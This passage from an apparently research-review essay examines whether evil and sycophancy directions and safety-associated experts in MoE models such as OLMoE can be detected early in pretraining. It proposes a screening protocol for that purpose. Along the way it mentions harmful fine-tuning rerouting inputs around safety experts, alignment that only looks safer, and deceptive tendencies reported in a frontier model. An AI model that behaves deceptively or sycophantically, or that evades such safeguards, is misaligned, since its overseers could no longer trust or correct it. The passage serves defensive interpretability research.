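Qian and colleagues also computed the average difference between activations on truthful and untruthful text at the halfway checkpoint and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. This raised the model's score for answers that were both truthful and informative from 0.37 to 0.68. A vector computed the same way from the chat model itself raised it to 0.66. The direction from the middle of pretraining was as useful as the one from the chat model, at least for questions like those used to find it.

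*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for four character traits in another dense model, OLMo-3-7B, at 17 checkpoints. Two of the traits, evil and sycophancy, bear directly on safety. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and let the model continue the story. A second language model picked out the continuations that were coherent and showed the trait. The team then took the average activation on these and subtracted the average for a harmless Alex to get the direction.

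The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and the one for evil had reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model writes coherent text. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens, so if its training went the same way, that checkpoint would already contain a direction for evil.

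These early directions kept changing. The first ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they still worked on the fully post-trained model. Their meaning also shifted early in training, as cruelty for pleasure became more common in the text the model wrote for evil characters. Early directions do not always last, however. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned version.

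Any model that learns to continue stories about villains needs to represent villainy, as OLMo-3 learned to do during normal training, so an evil direction also doesn't indicate that a model will turn out badly. A detector that reports only the presence of such a direction would flag every such model. To be useful, it would have to find something that differs between runs that end well and runs that don't, and neither study compares runs in this way.

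### Safety-associated experts

Several recent studies look for experts that matter to safety in finished, released MoE models. They include *SAFEx* (2025), *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) and *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). No published study seems to have traced the experts found this way back through pretraining.

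It is also uncertain how well such experts can be identified. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that in three released models, including OLMoE, routing statistics do not reliably show which experts carry refusal, and that part of the signal lies outside the experts.

The closest work to a developmental study is Reblitz-Richardson's search for moral content in OLMoE's experts. At step 5,000, classifiers for the experts in the best layer already averaged 92.1% accuracy, and those for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 experts exceeded 75%. The best layer's average then stayed between 92% and 94% until the end of pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that there are no moral experts to monitor.

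That conclusion is too strong for an experiment that bypassed the router. The evidence that the router ignores moral content is also weaker than it looks. The largest difference in any expert's average routing probability between moral and neutral sentences was 1.8 percentage points, which the paper calls negligible. But with 64 experts in a layer, the average probability is only 1.6%, so a difference of 1.8 points is more than an average expert's share. This is the largest of 1,024 differences, so some of it may be chance. Still, the result doesn't rule out that a few experts receive noticeably more moral text than neutral text.

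A model's representations may keep changing even when classifier accuracy is high from the first checkpoint. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a companion paper by Reblitz-Richardson, reports that in a dense model, classifier accuracy rose from about 59% to 95% in the first 4,000 steps and then stayed flat, but the amount of noise needed to defeat the classifiers kept changing for the remaining 33,000 steps. Some of this change may only reflect activations growing larger, since noise of a fixed size does less damage to large activations. Differences in activation size may also explain some of the finding that OLMoE's moral representations withstand 4.2 times less noise than those of a comparable dense model. Researchers who repeat the test should scale the noise to the activations.

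### From an early expert to later behaviour

Suppose a researcher finds an expert at step 5,000 that responds strongly to harmful requests. To conclude anything about the finished model from this, the researcher has to assume that the expert still receives the same inputs, stores the same information, and drives the behaviour in question. Even if all three assumptions hold through pretraining, post-training can make each of them false.

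In the OLMoE layers where routing is most stable, about 60% of the experts selected for a token at step 5,000 are still selected at the end of pretraining. That figure is for ordinary web text, and nobody has published an equivalent for harmful requests. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* reports that later fine-tuning on harmful data shifts the routing of harmful inputs away from the experts that safety depends on, and it proposes a training method that preserves the original routing.

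Freezing the router is a simpler remedy. In *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMoE and a DeepSeek model, freezing different parts in each half of the run. They recommend training everything in the first half and freezing the router in the second, which they found best for both reasoning and safety. The gain in reasoning was small, since OLMoE's average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across all nine combinations. Developers using an early detector can therefore hold routes steady during part of fine-tuning with little loss of reasoning accuracy.

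**The same contents.** Neurons inside OLMoE's experts change rank a good deal during pretraining. Post-training changes them much less. Zhou and colleagues compared the released models after each stage of post-training, using the same importance score as for pretraining. The table gives median rank correlations:

| Step | Level | OLMoE | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | neurons | 0.972 | 0.853 |
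| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | experts | 0.989 | 0.915 |
| Each later step | neurons and experts | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Most of the change therefore happens during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. In Instella-MoE, this stage reordered the neurons more than either of the two preceding training stages. The later steps, which include preference optimisation (training the model to favour one answer over another), made only small changes in Instella-MoE. These changes correlated weakly between one set of documents and another (0.15 and 0.18), so they were probably not a systematic reorganisation.

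This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find an expert's neurons in a base model and look for them again in the chat model. But the team chose no documents to test for harmful requests or refusals, so the neurons that matter for refusal could change places without much effect on these rankings.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that behaviour stayed the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out in OLMo-3 only after preference optimisation. Neuron rankings in the two MoE models barely changed at that stage. The comparison is only suggestive because the models are different, but small adjustments may change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving nearly every neuron's rank the same.

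**The same effect on behaviour.** Evidence that early directions still steer a finished model partly supports this link. Steering shows that later layers respond when a direction is added to the activations, but not that the model uses that direction without the intervention. Both steering studies also concern dense models, which have no experts to track.

An expert can also lose its influence on the model while what it has learned stays the same. According to *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, alignment training can make a model look safer by changing its routing, without correcting the unsafe experts. A researcher who had flagged such an expert during pretraining would find it unchanged but no longer used. Flagging it would still be useful, because later fine-tuning could route tokens to it again.

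### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, and none comes from a measurement. Suppose that a flagged expert has an 80% chance of still receiving the same inputs at the end of training. If it does, it has a 60% chance of holding the same contents, and if both are true, a 50% chance of driving the behaviour. The chance that the whole inference holds is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.24$$

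Each link has at least an even chance of holding, but the conclusion is probably false. Small errors in the estimates also compound. The correct probability would be 0.14 if every estimate were 0.1 too high, and 0.38 if every estimate were 0.1 too low.

Multiplying the figures works only because each one assumes that the earlier links held. Published studies don't provide such figures, since they measure routes in one experiment and neurons in another. If 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 had been measured separately, the chance that all three links hold could be anything from zero to 0.5.

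Even so, a 24% chance is high enough to justify checking the flagged expert at later checkpoints. If ten of OLMoE's 1,024 experts end up driving the behaviour, one picked at random has about a 1% chance of being among them, so the flagged expert is about 24 times as likely to matter. Checking it also takes little compute compared with training the model.

Now suppose that the screen flags nothing. Say that one model in five acquires the behaviour by the end of training. The screen can catch it only if the structure has already formed (50%), if it lies in the routed experts (50%) and if the test texts reveal it (80%). It therefore catches 20% of the models that will go wrong. Suppose that it also raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. After a negative result, the chance that the model will acquire the behaviour is

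$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

The negative result lowered the estimated risk from 20% to 17%. A positive result would have raised it to 50%. For a negative result to bring it below 3%, the screen would have to catch 90% of the models that will go wrong.

The false-alarm rate is optimistic, because a direction for evil probably exists in every capable model. If the screen flagged every model, the researcher would learn nothing about risk from a positive result, but might still learn where to look. The 50% chance that the structure has already formed may also be too high. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies misalignment that appears after narrow fine-tuning, and finds that it depends heavily on minor properties of the training data, such as the length of the answers. It reports only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. A pretraining checkpoint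 might therefore contain no sign of this kind of misbehaviour.

### A screening protocol

OLMoE's public checkpoints are enough to try an early detector and measure how often it is right. A workable protocol has five steps:

1. *Fix the probe texts.* The researcher writes matched pairs, such as a harmful and a harmless request with nearly the same wording, before looking at any checkpoint. Half of the pairs are for finding candidates and half for checking them. For base models, the requests have to become descriptions or stories, as in the tests with Alex. The texts then stay the same at every checkpoint, so that a change in the results can't come from a change in the questions.
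2. *Screen the experts at many checkpoints.* For each expert, the researcher records how many tokens it receives from each half of a pair and how much it adds to the layer's output. This needs only ordinary forward passes with the model's own routes. If each of the 1,024 experts has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about ten will do so at every checkpoint. Requiring them to pass again on the second half of the pairs reduces the expected number to 0.1.
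3. *Look inside the candidates.* Neuron importance scores show which parts of the expert respond to the harmful texts. A crosscoder trained on that expert can show whether a feature persists while its neurons change.
4. *Refit the classifiers.* At each checkpoint, the researcher trains a new classifier and also applies the old one unchanged. If only the new one works, the model still has the information but represents it in another direction. The refitted classifier can't establish continuity by itself, because it would detect a newly formed representation just as readily as an old one.
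5. *Confirm the effect.* The researcher removes the candidate's contribution, at the early checkpoint and in the finished model, and measures how the response to the probe texts changes. Removing other experts that receive as many tokens provides a comparison. Transplanting the early expert into the later model then tests whether its function has lasted.

A screen that aims to rank experts needs thousands of test texts. Reblitz-Richardson trained each classifier on 384 sentences, each represented by 2,048 numbers. With so many numbers per sentence, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of the training sentences, including a random one, so only its accuracy on new sentences is informative. The test set had 96 sentences, so an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. That is too large to rank 64 experts whose average accuracy is 93%. Computation is less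 of an obstacle, since the original analysis of 11 checkpoints ran on a laptop.

The screen should also keep testing experts that it did not flag at first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) finds that as OLMoE trains, a growing share of its experts is important for a given task. A list made at step 5,000 would miss the experts that became important later.

Running the protocol forwards would show how many early candidates still matter at the end of training, replacing the invented 24% with a measurement. Researchers should also run it backwards, starting with the experts that affect refusal in the finished instruction-tuned OLMoE and checking whether the screen would have flagged the same indices at step 5,000. This would show how much the screen misses, and therefore how far a negative result can be trusted. It would also study safety-associated experts through pretraining, which no published work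 seems to have done.

### What the screen would miss

Attention layers have no router in any of these models, so the routing record doesn't show a safety-relevant mechanism in an attention head unless the mechanism changes which experts later routers select. Researchers can examine the heads separately, with tests like the one for induction heads, but they need to know in advance what the head is supposed to do.

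Screening by route also fails for shared experts, because every token goes to them whether or not the request is harmful. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that in models with both shared and routed experts, the most frequently active experts for its tasks were all shared ones. Qiu and colleagues report that shared experts make training more stable but reduce specialisation. The full title of *SEAL* (2026) includes the phrase "Shared Expert ALignment", which suggests that some developers may put safety behaviour in shared experts on purpose. A researcher can still apply the last three steps of the protocol to a shared expert.

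A more basic limit is timing, because some of the behaviour that worries developers most involves an assistant pursuing a task over many steps, and a base model has no such task. If the tendencies OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra came from post-training, a screen of its pretraining checkpoints might have found a concept of deception, which every capable model has, but nothing that distinguished the model from its predecessors. For such cases, developers would do better to save checkpoints frequently during post-training and start the screen there.

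Finally, outside researchers can't run any of this on the models that matter most, because developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints of frontier systems. K2-Horizon's larger model is the best public test of whether results from OLMoE hold at a larger scale. The developers of frontier systems have everything they need. OpenAI already requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. A company with such a process could run the screen on its own checkpoints and compare the flagged experts with the evaluation results. It would need to do this for several models to learn whether early findings predict late failures.
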